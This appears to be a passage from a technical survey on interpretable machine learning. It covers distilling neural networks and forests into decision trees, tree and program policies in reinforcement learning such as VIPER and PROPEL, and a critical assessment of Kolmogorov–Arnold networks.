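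In 2006, Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil published model compression, a method of training a small model to imitate a large ensemble, mainly to save memory and time. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) introduced the name "distillation" and credited Caruana and his collaborators with pioneering a version of the idea.

Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained networks with few layers to imitate deep ones. On speech and image recognition, the shallow networks reached accuracies that only deep models had achieved before, in some cases with no more parameters than the deep models. A shallow network is still a black box, but the result shows that a class of models can contain much more accurate models than developers usually find by training on labels. The same could be true of small decision trees.

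Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained a tree that makes gradual decisions to imitate a neural network. Each split multiplies every input feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the possible answers, and the prediction comes from the leaf that the example is most likely to reach. Because small changes in the weights change the output smoothly, the developer can train all the splits together, as in a neural network.

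They trained trees of depth eight or nine, first on the labels alone and then with a neural network or an ensemble of networks as the teacher. For the digits, they mixed the network's outputs with the true labels. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Data | Tree trained on labels | Tree trained with a teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45 | 96.76 | 99.21 |
| Letters, described by numerical measurements | 78.0 | 81.0 | 95.9 |
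| Connect 4 positions | 78.63 | 80.60 | not reported |

Training the tree to imitate the network closed about half of the accuracy gap between them on the digits, though the tree still made four times as many mistakes as the network. On the letters, it closed only a sixth of the gap. The remaining gap of 15 points suggests that no tree of this form and size comes close to the networks' accuracy, although the training may also have failed to find a better tree.

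These trees are also hard to read. A tree of depth eight has 255 splits, each with a weight for every one of the 784 pixels, and a single prediction passes through eight of them. A reader can view each split's weights as a picture. In a smaller tree, one split separated 3s from 8s based on whether there was ink where the ends of a 3 would join to make an 8. Averaging over all the leaves makes predictions slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then involve every split, so Frosst and Hinton used a single leaf.

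### Copying a forest exactly

TREPAN and the soft tree only approximate their teachers. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents a method for turning a random forest into a single tree that gives the same answer for every possible input. The name comes from Breiman and Shang, who in 1996 used an ensemble to generate data for a "born-again" tree, with no guarantee that the tree would always agree with the ensemble.

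An exact copy is possible because a forest uses a limited number of cut-offs. If its trees split age only at 21 and 25, and prior offences only at 2 and 4, the cut-offs divide all possible people into nine cells, and the forest treats everyone in a cell alike. The single tree needs no other cut-offs. For any block of cells, the depth of the shallowest exact tree is

- 0 if the forest gives the same answer throughout the block;
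- otherwise, 1 + the depth of the deeper side, for the cut that makes this smallest.

The program works this out for smaller and smaller blocks and stores each result for reuse. But the number of cells grows quickly. For example, nine cut-offs on each of ten columns give ten billion. The problem is NP-hard, and so is even checking that a given tree matches the forest.

Vidal and colleagues applied the method to forests of ten trees, each at most three splits deep. They chose six datasets on which these forests clearly beat a single tree from CART. The table gives the average number of leaves for four of them:

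| Data | Whole forest | Shallowest exact tree | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Shallowest tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| Pima diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| FICO credit | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| Average of all six | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

An exact copy can be far larger than the forest, because it must reproduce the forest's answers even for combinations of traits that don't occur, such as being male and pregnant. Pruning removes any split that has no training cases on one side. The pruned tree still matches the forest on every training case but may differ on new ones. Its test accuracy averaged 80.3% over the six datasets, compared with 80.4% for the forest.

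On these datasets, a single tree of moderate size could do as well as a small forest, but CART had failed to find it. This supports Rudin's complaint that poor search makes interpretable models look worse than they are. But a forest of ten shallow trees is a weak black box. On the FICO data, it was right 69.7% of the time, while the Duke team's additive model reached 73.8% with differently prepared inputs. On the COMPAS records, the forest and its 31-leaf copy were both right 66.0% of the time. The three-rule lists that CORELS learned directly from the labels scored 66.5%, so imitating the forest there produced a longer model with no extra accuracy.

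### When a small tree can imitate the target at all

A neural network has no list of cut-offs to copy, and there may be no small tree that closely matches its output. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) worked out when such a tree exists. They start with a class of simple conditions that the tree may use and a target, which can be any yes-or-no function, such as a trained network's output.

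They call the target *approximable* if, for any mix of cases, some finite tree disagrees with it on as small a share of them as anyone asks. They call it *interpretable* if there is also a limit on the tree's depth that depends only on the share of disagreement allowed. (For a given mix of cases, the limit has to hold only once that share is small enough.)

Their main theorem says that if the conditions have a finite VC dimension, there are only three possibilities. Suppose the target is "yes" inside a disc and "no" outside it:

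- *Not approximable.* Every condition concerns only horizontal position. The centre of the disc and a point outside it, directly above the centre, satisfy exactly the same conditions, so every tree gets one of them wrong.
- *Approximable but not interpretable.* The conditions can use any straight line. Enough lines will trace the circle as closely as we like, but if the cases crowd ever closer to its edge, the tree needs more and more of them.
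- *Interpretable, with one depth limit for every mix of cases and every level of accuracy.* There is an empty gap just outside the disc. If the gap is 10% of the radius, the edge of an octagon fits inside it, so eight lines are enough to classify every case correctly. If the gap is 1%, it takes 23.

There is no case between the last two possibilities, such as one where the depth has to grow slowly as the required accuracy rises. The proof starts with a fixed depth at which, for any mix of cases, some tree does slightly better than guessing. A majority vote among enough of these trees matches the target almost perfectly. The proof then turns the vote into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. The number of trees in the vote doesn't depend on the required accuracy, so neither does the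 final depth.

Under the third possibility, the tree can still be too deep for a person to read. A vote among 100 trees of depth three becomes one tree of depth up to 300. With 13 yes-or-no columns, as in the Florida data, every target falls under the third possibility, because a tree that checks all 13 columns can reproduce any function of them, but such a tree can have 8,192 leaves.

The second possibility rules out only a depth limit that works for every mix of cases. A hospital just needs a tree that works for its own patients, and a shallow one may do so if few of them are near the boundary.

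Bressan and colleagues do not address how much data or computing it takes to find the tree. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a network in reasonable time by using the network's internal activity as well as its outputs. The algorithm assumes that this activity encodes each path through the tree in a simple linear form. That may hold if the network has in effect learned a tree, but the algorithm does not help if the network has learned something else.

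### Tabular foundation models as teachers

Tabular foundation models are now the most accurate black boxes on many tables, which makes them natural teachers for a readable model. However, they make predictions from past cases and their outcomes, so if a developer asks for the risk of a patient who is already among those cases, the model can repeat the recorded outcome. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model assigned over 99.9% probability to the true answer for such cases. A readable model trained on these outputs would learn almost nothing beyond the original labels. Developers can avoid this by splitting the data into five parts and getting predictions for each part from a model that has seen only the other four.

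Tanna and colleagues tested imitation on 153 datasets. Their best teacher had an average AUC of 0.908. Boosted trees averaged 0.872 when trained on the labels alone and 0.882 when trained with the teacher, so imitation closed a little over a quarter of the gap. They report that the student reached 96.5% of the teacher's AUC, but by the same measure the trees trained without a teacher reached about 95%.

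The average gain over CatBoost was 0.011 on tables with up to 21 columns and 0.001 on wider ones. On a table of internet advertisements with 1,558 columns, the teacher did slightly worse than CatBoost and the student did worse than both. Training on the teacher's probabilities didn't always help either. For small neural network students on five small datasets, training on the true labels, weighted by the teacher's confidence, gave an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.829 for a mix of labels and the teacher's probabilities.

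None of these students is readable, since each boosted model has 300 trees of depth six. The aim was speed, and the tree students took a few milliseconds per prediction instead of at least 151. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a commercial tool that converts a foundation model into a small network or a tree ensemble, and suggests it for users with interpretability requirements. A tree ensemble might satisfy a rule that lists permitted model types, but it would still be too complex for a person to follow.

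Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, use a foundation model only to choose which combinations of inputs to add to a readable model, an EBM. Their method, TabDistill, applies a post-hoc explanation method to the foundation model to find which inputs it uses in combination. The combinations that come up most often across the training cases become extra terms in the EBM, which then learns its curves from the true outcomes. Some terms combine three inputs, which a standard EBM can't do. For used cars, for example, TabDistill found that the effect of location on price differed between sport models and other cars.

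On small regression datasets, Jia and colleagues ranked six models by average error. The foundation model had an average rank of 1.63, the EBM with the borrowed terms 2.26, boosted trees 3.30 and a single decision tree 4.78. The EBM's result is encouraging for a readable model, but ranks don't measure the size of the gaps between models. The comparison also leaves out an ordinary EBM, so it doesn't show how much the foundation model contributed.

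In a direct comparison, TabDistill did clearly better than FAST, the usual way of choosing feature pairs for an EBM, when the EBM could have only one interaction term. The two were close with eight terms, and FAST had the higher AUC with six. A teacher seems most useful here when the developer wants a model with few terms and has to choose them well.

### Whether imitation removes the accuracy cost

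Imitating a black box doesn't add any models to the interpretable class, so it can't reduce the accuracy gap between the best interpretable model and the best black box. It can only help a developer get closer to the best interpretable model. Many published comparisons set a poorly trained tree against a good black box, so imitation can shrink the gap they report without changing the gap between the best models of each kind.

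Imitation suited the heart patients' data because there were few records, the network was accurate and the program for growing trees was weak. A hospital with plenty of records and an optimal search program such as CORELS would probably gain much less. Its readable model would also copy the black box's faults. A tree that imitated the old pneumonia network might well predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, although doctors could at least see that rule in the tree and remove it.

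Distillation can also help to measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Since the teacher can label any number of realistic invented cases, the developer can keep adding them until the student stops improving. Almost all the remaining disagreement then comes from the limits of the student's form or from a search that missed the best student. If an optimal search program proves that no tree with 16 leaves can agree with the network more closely, the tree's form is the cause. Suppose that tree still disagrees with the network on 10% of real patients, with the network correct for 8% of patients and the tree correct for the other 2%. The tree is then six percentage points less accurate, and the hospital has to allow more leaves, try another kind of readable model or accept the lower accuracy.

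## Decision-tree and program policies in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a computer learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over many steps. The rule that maps each situation to an action is its policy, and the total reward is its return. When a decision tree steers a car, a mistake changes where the car is, and the next decision starts from there, whereas a tree that imitates a diagnostic network can make a mistake about one patient without affecting the next.

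For single predictions, a student that agrees with its teacher 99.9% of the time can be at most a tenth of a percentage point less accurate. This guarantee doesn't extend to sequences of decisions. If a student driving a car makes a wrong move on 0.1% of steps, at random, and any wrong move causes a crash, it has an 82% chance of getting through 200 steps but only a 14% chance of getting through 2,000. A mistake that doesn't cause a crash can still put the car somewhere the teacher never went, such as halfway onto the grass, where the training data contain no example of how to recover.

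In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for a short program that could drive in a racing simulator by imitating a neural network. They first used only situations from the network's own laps. After twelve hours, the search had found no program that could finish a lap. The search succeeded when they also recorded what the network would do in situations that the program itself got into.

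### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used the same remedy in VIPER, a method for extracting a decision tree from a neural network:

1. Let the network play, and record each situation along with the action it chose.
2. Draw a training set from the records, picking situations more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
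3. Fit a decision tree to that training set with CART.
4. Let the tree play. For every situation it reaches, record what the network would have done, and add this to the records.
5. Return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

An older method, DAgger, has the same loop without the weighting in step 2. VIPER's weight for a situation s is

V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) for any action a,

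where Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a now and following the network afterwards, and V(s) is the same estimate for the network's own choice. Take the video game Pong. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst action might lower the expected score from 20 to 19, which gives a weight of 1. When the ball is heading away, the worst action might cost only 0.05 points, so that situation turns up in the training set a twentieth as often. A small tree has few splits, and the weights concentrate them where they affect the score.

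Bastani and colleagues prove that with such weights, the loss of return grows in proportion to the number of steps, provided the student is accurate in the critical situations. The earlier guarantee for DAgger allowed the loss to grow with the square of the number of steps. Their proof doesn't cover decision trees, because it needs a smoother training problem, so the evidence for VIPER's trees is experimental.

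On Atari Pong, VIPER's tree and the network both won every point, for a perfect score of 21. The tree had 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for the smallest DAgger tree with that score. The tree's task was easier than the network's in one respect, because it received the position and speed of the ball and paddle as numbers, while the network played from pixels.

A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees aren't interpretable in Lipton's sense of simulatability, because nobody could work through them unaided. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could check. In a simplified Pong with a wall instead of an opponent, they extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle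 moved back and forth and could miss the ball. After adding one split to correct this, they used the solver to prove that the new tree never loses. The original network didn't have this fault, but they couldn't tell whether it had others.

### Short programs for a racing car

Verma and colleagues wanted policies that a person could read as computer code. They supplied a template that switches between PID controllers, a standard tool in engineering. A PID controller compares a measurement with a target and adds up three terms, based on the current gap, the sum of recent gaps and how fast the measurement is changing. The search then filled in the conditions and numbers by imitating a neural network. One of the programs it found controls the accelerator in TORCS, the racing simulator:

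- If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, set the target engine speed to 0.44. Otherwise set it to 0.40.
- Accelerator = 3.97 × (target − engine speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps) + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − current engine speed).

If the engine speed has held steady at 0.42, the gap on the centre line is 0.02 and the output is 3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.10, or about 0.08. Off the centre line, the gap is −0.02 and the output is about −0.08. The program uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. An engineer can follow every step but can't tell from the program why 48.79 is a good number.

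The programs were slower than the network. They took 62 seconds per lap on an easy track, compared with the network's 54, and 159 seconds on the harder Aalborg track, compared with 110. Without the human template, the search found no program that finished a lap on either track.

A program that only copies a network can't use a better strategy that suits short programs. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get around this with PROPEL. It adds a small neural correction to the current program, trains the correction to increase the return, and then fits a new program to the combination of the two. Repeating this improves the program step by step. PROPEL can also produce decision trees. These are the median lap times over 25 training runs, with the share of runs that ended in a crash:

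| Track | Neural network | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 79 s (24%) | 94 s (4%) | 78 s (4%) |
| E-Road | 90 s (28%) | 119 s (4%) | 79 s (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101 s (40%) | 147 s (12%) | 110 s (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | Crashed (68%) | 125 s (16%) | 119 s (24%) |
| Alpine-2 | Crashed (92%) | 257 s (16%) | 236 s (36%) |

The trees matched or beat the network on every track except Aalborg, and both kinds of PROPEL policy crashed much less often. But PROPEL, unlike the network, started from a simple hand-written controller that never crashed but took 313 seconds to lap G-Track. When the researchers started PROPEL from a trained network instead, it also failed on several tracks, so much of PROPEL's reliability probably came from the hand-written controller.

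### Training a tree without a teacher

A network's strategy may be too intricate for a small tree to copy, even if the tree could do well with a simpler one. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that the trees VIPER trains to imitate a network are not the best possible for their size. Training a tree directly, without a network to copy, is difficult because the usual methods improve a policy through many small adjustments, and a small change to a tree's threshold usually doesn't change its decisions.

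*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) presents DTPO, a method that replaces the whole tree in each round of training. DTPO starts with a single leaf that picks actions at random. In each round, it runs the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimates which actions turned out better than expected. It then raises the probabilities of those actions, lowers the others and fits a new tree to the adjusted probabilities. After training, each leaf takes its most probable action.

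*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, which keeps one tree and adjusts its splits. SYMPOL chooses actions with ordinary yes-or-no splits but calculates the adjustments as if the splits were gradual. Both methods use a neural network only during training, to estimate how promising each situation is.

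Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with a neural network and with trees of up to eight levels that imitated a network. Higher returns are better:

| Task | SYMPOL tree | Imitating tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Swing up a two-part arm | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Drive a weak car out of a valley | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Swing up a pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
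| Land a spacecraft | −57 | −150 | 241 |

On the first three tasks, the SYMPOL tree did about as well as the network. SYMPOL's policies averaged about 50 nodes, compared with 292 for the imitating trees. In the valley task, the main rule is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. The tree did worse on the pendulum and failed at landing the spacecraft.

Marton and colleagues say their trees may not suit tasks governed by physical relationships. A safe landing depends on combinations of height, speed and tilt, which are hard for a tree to handle, as the rotated tables were. This can't be the whole explanation, because a soft decision tree, which combines all the inputs at every split, scored only −124. Trees did better on grids of squares, where the inputs are categories such as "wall" or "lava". On one grid with a gap in a wall of lava, SYMPOL's return was 0.95 and the network's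 was 0.76.

In Vos and Verwer's experiments, how well trees compared with networks depended heavily on the choice of network. At balancing the pole, DTPO, which trains a tree directly, scored 494 with at most 16 leaves, while one standard network scored 493 and another 306. VIPER imitated the weaker network and scored 367. On a pendulum task with only two possible pushes, both networks scored about −150, VIPER scored −207 and DTPO scored −628, so direct training is not reliably better than imitation. One of the tree methods outperformed both networks in 4 of the 17 environments tested.

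### Whether programs generalise better

A policy can succeed in training for reasons that don't carry over to a new situation. Marton and colleagues trained a SYMPOL tree to cross a grid to a goal that was always in the same corner. They could see from the tree that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. They expected it to get stuck when they moved the goal and the lava, and it did. Neural networks failed in the same way. The tree form made the fault easy to see but didn't prevent it, and the researchers fixed it by retraining on grids with random layouts.

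Supporters of program policies have made the stronger claim that short programs generalise better than networks. In the 2018 racing experiments, the programs finished all four tracks they had not trained on, while the network crashed on each. The PROPEL experiments also tested each policy on the four tracks it had not trained on. Most of the programs finished a lap in 10 of the 20 combinations of training and test track, while most of the networks did so in 2.

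Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the racing programs succeeded on new tracks because they drove slowly. The original reward for each moment was

β × speed × cos θ − speed × |sin θ| − speed × |d|,

with β equal to 1. Here θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. When the car points straight ahead, this simplifies to speed × (β − |d|). Driving faster then pays whenever |d| is below 1. The researchers lowered β to 0.5, so that it pays only when |d| is below 0.5, and trained new networks. These are the lap times in seconds:

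| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 62 | 54 | 77 |
| G-Track-2 | 101 | Crashed | 108 |
| E-Road | 112 | Crashed | 114 |
| Aalborg (training) | 159 | 110 | 144 |
| Alpine-2 | 197 | Crashed | 193 |
| Ruudskogen | 200 | Crashed | 166 |

Only 13 of the 30 cautious networks learned to complete laps of G-Track-1. Of those, 10 also finished G-Track-2 and 9 finished E-Road. On Aalborg, 4 of 15 learned to complete laps, and all 4 finished both new tracks. A developer can discard the networks that fail in training but can't tell in advance which of the others will crash on a new track.

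Rajabpour and colleagues found a different problem in Karel, a grid world where a simulated robot moves around and picks up markers. In the earlier comparison, the programs received only the squares next to the robot as input, while one of the networks received the whole grid. After training on small grids, this network scored almost zero on 100-by-100 grids. The researchers gave a simple network the same nearby squares as the programs, plus its own last action, which shows whether the robot is going up or down a staircase. This network got perfect scores on four of five tasks on the large grids, compared with two for the programs. A policy that receives only nearby squares can learn to follow the wall on its right, which works in a maze of any size.

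Neither kind of policy did well at leaving a parking space. Training used gaps of 12 to 13.5 units between the parked cars, and the test used gaps of 11 to 12. The networks' success rate fell from 86% in training to 18% in the test, and the programs' rate fell from 26% to 16%. Two of the 30 programs handled every test case, but none of the 15 networks did.

These results undermine the claim that program form alone explains the earlier success on new tracks and larger grids, but they don't entirely remove the programs' practical advantage. Rajabpour and colleagues knew that the racing networks had crashed on the new tracks and chose a reward to prevent it, whereas the original programs were cautious without anyone planning for those tracks.

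Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to generalise better on tasks that require structured memory, such as finding the shortest path through a nearly empty maze. They had a language model write and revise Python programs, and after 21 rounds the model produced breadth-first search, which works on a maze of any size. A network with memory scored only 0.09 out of 1, even on the small training mazes. But this was a single run, and the program could jump between distant squares as it searched.

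### Controlling a wind farm

Most of these tasks are games, but *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) studies a commercial decision at Norther, a 370-megawatt Belgian offshore wind farm. The farm sells its forecast output a day ahead and pays or receives an "imbalance price" for any deviation. If the grid has too much power, the farm can save money by producing less. But the price is settled only after each 15-minute period, and a farm this large can change it by cutting its output too far.

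The researchers first trained a neural policy, then fitted an EBM to its actions. The EBM used five inputs, including the latest price estimate and a forecast of the grid's surplus or shortage. With expert advice, they then removed or replaced effects that nobody could justify to the grid operator. For example, the full EBM tended to raise output when the farm had already produced more than it had sold in that period. This makes sense as part of a deliberate strategy, but the excess might come from a bad wind forecast. They replaced the effect with one that also accounts for the forecast error.

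They also gave more weight in training to actions that had earned more than a simple price rule would have, much as VIPER favours costly situations. They trained the policies on 18 months of data and tested them on the next six:

| Policy | Average cost per megawatt per period | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No control | €3.22 | – |
| Price rule common in the industry | €1.47 | 54% |
| Decision tree, three levels | €0.75 | 77% |
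| Expert-edited EBM | €0.63 | 80% |
| Expert-edited EBM with weighting | €0.58 | 82% |
| Full EBM | €0.36 | 89% |
| Neural policy | €0.21 | 93% |

The edited and weighted EBM costs €0.37 more than the neural policy. For the whole farm, that comes to about €137 every 15 minutes, or nearly €5 million a year at the same rate. More than half of the extra cost comes from moving from the full EBM, which has 15 terms, to the edited one, which has seven, so the experts' restrictions added more to the cost than the additive form did.

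The weighting lowered costs by 8%, although both edited versions of the EBM explained the same 57% of the variation in the neural policy's actions. A measure of average agreement can therefore miss an improvement in the few decisions that matter most.

Reading the EBM also showed the researchers that it cut output more sharply at prices between −€150 and −€200 per megawatt-hour than just outside that range, which they hadn't expected. They suggest that other companies may react only at lower prices, so there is less risk that everyone cuts output at once. If so, the pattern could stop working when those companies change their rules, and the operator would know which curve to check. Nobody has yet run the EBM on the real farm. The tests used the farm's measurements and a simulation of how its actions would affect the price.

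### Task size and observations

Bastani and colleagues' trees show how quickly a policy can outgrow what a person can read:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Make a simulated two-legged animal run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The trees did as well as the networks on the first three tasks and scored only 4% lower on the last. But a person could follow only the first two trees with reasonable effort. A Pong tree a sixth of the size, with 127 nodes, scored 20, one point lower than the larger tree. SYMPOL's failed landings suggest that a size limit can reduce performance far more on other tasks, although a better training method might find a small tree that lands safely.

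A policy's inputs matter as much as its size. The racing programs received engine speed and track position, the wind-farm EBM received prices and forecasts, and the Pong tree received the ball's coordinates. Verma and colleagues left policies that work from camera images to future work. To play Pong from the screen with a readable tree, a developer would first need a network to locate the ball and paddle, as in a concept bottleneck model. The tree could then miss the ball despite applying every rule correctly, if the network misjudged the ball's position.

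## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Small decision trees do badly at tasks that depend on smooth combinations of inputs, such as landing a spacecraft. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is a neural network designed for smooth relationships. Each connection is a curve that a person can plot, and each node only adds up the values it receives. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *KAN* and claimed that it was more accurate and easier to interpret than an ordinary network. If that were true in general, people could choose an interpretable network without losing accuracy.

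### The theorem

In the 1950s the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that addition and functions of a single input are enough to build any continuous function of n inputs, each between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = sum over q from 1 to 2n + 1 of Φ_q( φ_{q,1}(x₁) + … + φ_{q,n}(xₙ) ).

Each inner function φ transforms one input, and each outer function Φ transforms one of the sums. Two inputs need 10 inner and 5 outer functions, and ten inputs need 210 and 21. Multiplication gives an idea of how this can work:

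xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4.

If x is 3 and y is 2, the right-hand side is (25 − 1) / 4 = 6. It multiplies two inputs using only sums, differences and squares, and squaring takes a single input.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's inner functions can be jagged or even fractal, meaning that they stay jagged however far one zooms in. This can make the functions hard to learn from data, even though the theorem seems to reduce any learning problem to fitting a few curves. A learning algorithm fills the gaps between training cases by assuming that the curve is fairly smooth. On a fractal curve, the values at 0.50 and 0.51 barely help to predict the value at 0.505. In 1989 Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio concluded that the theorem was irrelevant to neural networks.

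The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem doesn't make models readable. It applies to every continuous function, including the output of almost any neural network, so even networks that people can't interpret can be broken into one-input functions.

### A curve on every connection

Liu and colleagues kept the idea of adding one-input curves but dropped the theorem's fixed shape. According to Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*, Liu's first prototypes had two layers and performed poorly. The published design can have any number of layers, so it can use smooth curves to represent some functions that might require jagged curves with only two layers.

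Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) are usually compared with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the standard fully connected networks. In an MLP, each connection multiplies its input by a weight, and each node adds the results and applies a fixed curve to the total. In a KAN, each connection applies its own learned curve, and each node only adds the results. The curves are mainly splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly. More and shorter pieces make a curve more flexible.

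A 2-5-1 KAN has two inputs, five middle nodes and one output, so it has 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 15 curves. This is the shape in the theorem for two inputs. A KAN with a single layer and one output computes

φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φₙ(xₙ),

which is a GAM without pairwise terms. Anything a KAN adds to a GAM comes from its later layers, which apply curves to sums of other curves.

Liu and colleagues turn a trained network into a formula as follows:

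1. Train a network that is larger than necessary, with a penalty that flattens curves it doesn't need.
2. Remove any middle node if all the curves leading into it, or all those leading out, are close to zero.
3. Replace each remaining curve with a named function f, such as a sine or a square, stretched and shifted to fit: c × f(ax + b) + d.
4. Train the numbers a, b, c and d again.

"KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" gives an example using data generated from exp(sin(πx) + y²). A network with two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output was reduced to one with a single hidden node. Its three remaining curves looked like a sine, a square and an exponential. The final formula matched the original, with π rounded to 3.14.

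### The original claims

Liu and colleagues proved that if a function has a smooth representation of this kind, doubling the number of pieces in each cubic spline divides a bound on the error by 16, however many inputs there are. In one of their experiments, doubling the pieces divided the typical error by about 8.

"KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" compared KANs with multilayer perceptrons on 15 special functions from mathematics and physics, and the best KAN was more accurate on all of them. On 27 equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, the two kinds of network were about equally accurate on average.

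Liu and colleagues' most striking claim was that a KAN with about 100 parameters solved a differential equation with a squared error 100 times smaller (a typical error ten times smaller) than that of an MLP with about 10,000. They warned that the comparison might be unfair to MLPs because the true solution was a short formula, and that KANs usually took ten times as long to train. In 2024, Khemraj Shukla and colleagues compared the two on a wider range of differential equations and found that the original spline-based KANs lacked accuracy and efficiency. Versions with other curves did about as well as MLPs but sometimes failed to train.

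Two further examples were meant to show that KANs could help scientists. The first came from knot theory, which studies closed loops of string. Mathematicians describe a knot by its invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone bends the loop. A team at Google DeepMind had trained a network to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others, and this had led mathematicians to a new theorem. Liu and colleagues repeated the prediction with a 17-1-14 KAN:

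| Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's MLP | 300,000 | 78.0% |
| KAN | 200 | 81.6% |
| Later MLP from Georgia Tech | 60 | 80% |

Researchers at Georgia Tech obtained the last result soon after the KAN paper appeared, and Liu and colleagues added it to a later version. DeepMind's network was evidently far larger than the problem needed, so the KAN's huge reduction in parameters is weak evidence for the merits of KANs.

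The second example came from physics. In some materials, irregularities trap electrons at certain energies and let others spread, and physicists want a formula for the boundary. For one model, the correct boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the energy and α and λ describe the material. The KAN gave

1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0,

which classified 99.0% of cases correctly. Dividing by 21.06 turns the main terms into αE + 2.14λ − 2.59. A physicist who already knows the answer can recognise it, but anyone else would have to guess that the four smaller terms should go.

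### Tests at equal size and equal compute

Comparing KANs and MLPs by parameter count favors KANs, because a KAN does more arithmetic with each parameter. By the formulas in *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024), a KAN connection with a three-piece cubic spline has 9 parameters and takes about 204 operations, while an MLP connection has 1 parameter and takes 2. *PowerMLP* (2024), which proposes a faster alternative to KANs, similarly reports more than 20 operations per parameter for a KAN and fewer than 2 for an MLP. A KAN therefore needs over ten times the compute of an MLP with the same number of parameters.

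Yu and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 28 tasks and compared them at equal parameters and at equal compute:

| Tasks | Equal parameters | Equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| 8 general machine-learning datasets | MLP better on 6, KAN on 1 | Same |
| 8 image datasets | MLP better on all | Same |
| 2 audio datasets | MLP better on both | Same |
| 2 text datasets | MLP better on 1, KAN slightly better on 1 | MLP better on 1, slightly better on 1 |
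| 8 mathematical formulas | KAN better on 7 | KAN better on 2, MLP on 1 |

Once the MLP had spline curves too, it matched or beat the KAN on every formula. The KAN's advantage seems to have come from its flexible curves, which an MLP can also use, and not from putting a separate curve on every connection, the feature that makes a KAN easier to read. Vikas Dhiman had made a related objection in a review quoted in the forum thread *kan kolmogorov arnold networks*. He described KANs as MLPs with splines and argued that the KAN paper hardly used the theorem in its name.

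Yu and colleagues recorded each network's best test accuracy during training, which makes both kinds of network look better than they are. This probably favoured KANs, since the researchers tried more combinations of settings for them. However, most training runs lasted only 20 passes through the data, and longer runs might have helped KANs more.

Other comparisons have favoured KANs. Eleonora Poeta and colleagues reported in 2024 that KANs matched or beat MLPs on tabular datasets but needed more computation. *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) reports that a KAN classified 98.4% of wines correctly, compared with 96.3% for an MLP, and was far more accurate at squaring and cubing numbers. But squaring and cubing take a single input, and a one-input KAN can be just a spline, so these two tests are weak evidence about networks that combine several inputs.

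None of these studies measures how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model for tabular data. An MLP is rarely the most accurate black box on such data, so a KAN that beats one could still be much less accurate than boosted trees or a tabular foundation model.

### Readable curves in an unreadable network

*SW-KAN* (2026) repeats the common claim that a KAN is itself interpretable, rather than merely explained afterwards, because a person can inspect its curves and extract formulas from them. However, a person can read each curve without understanding what the curves do together.

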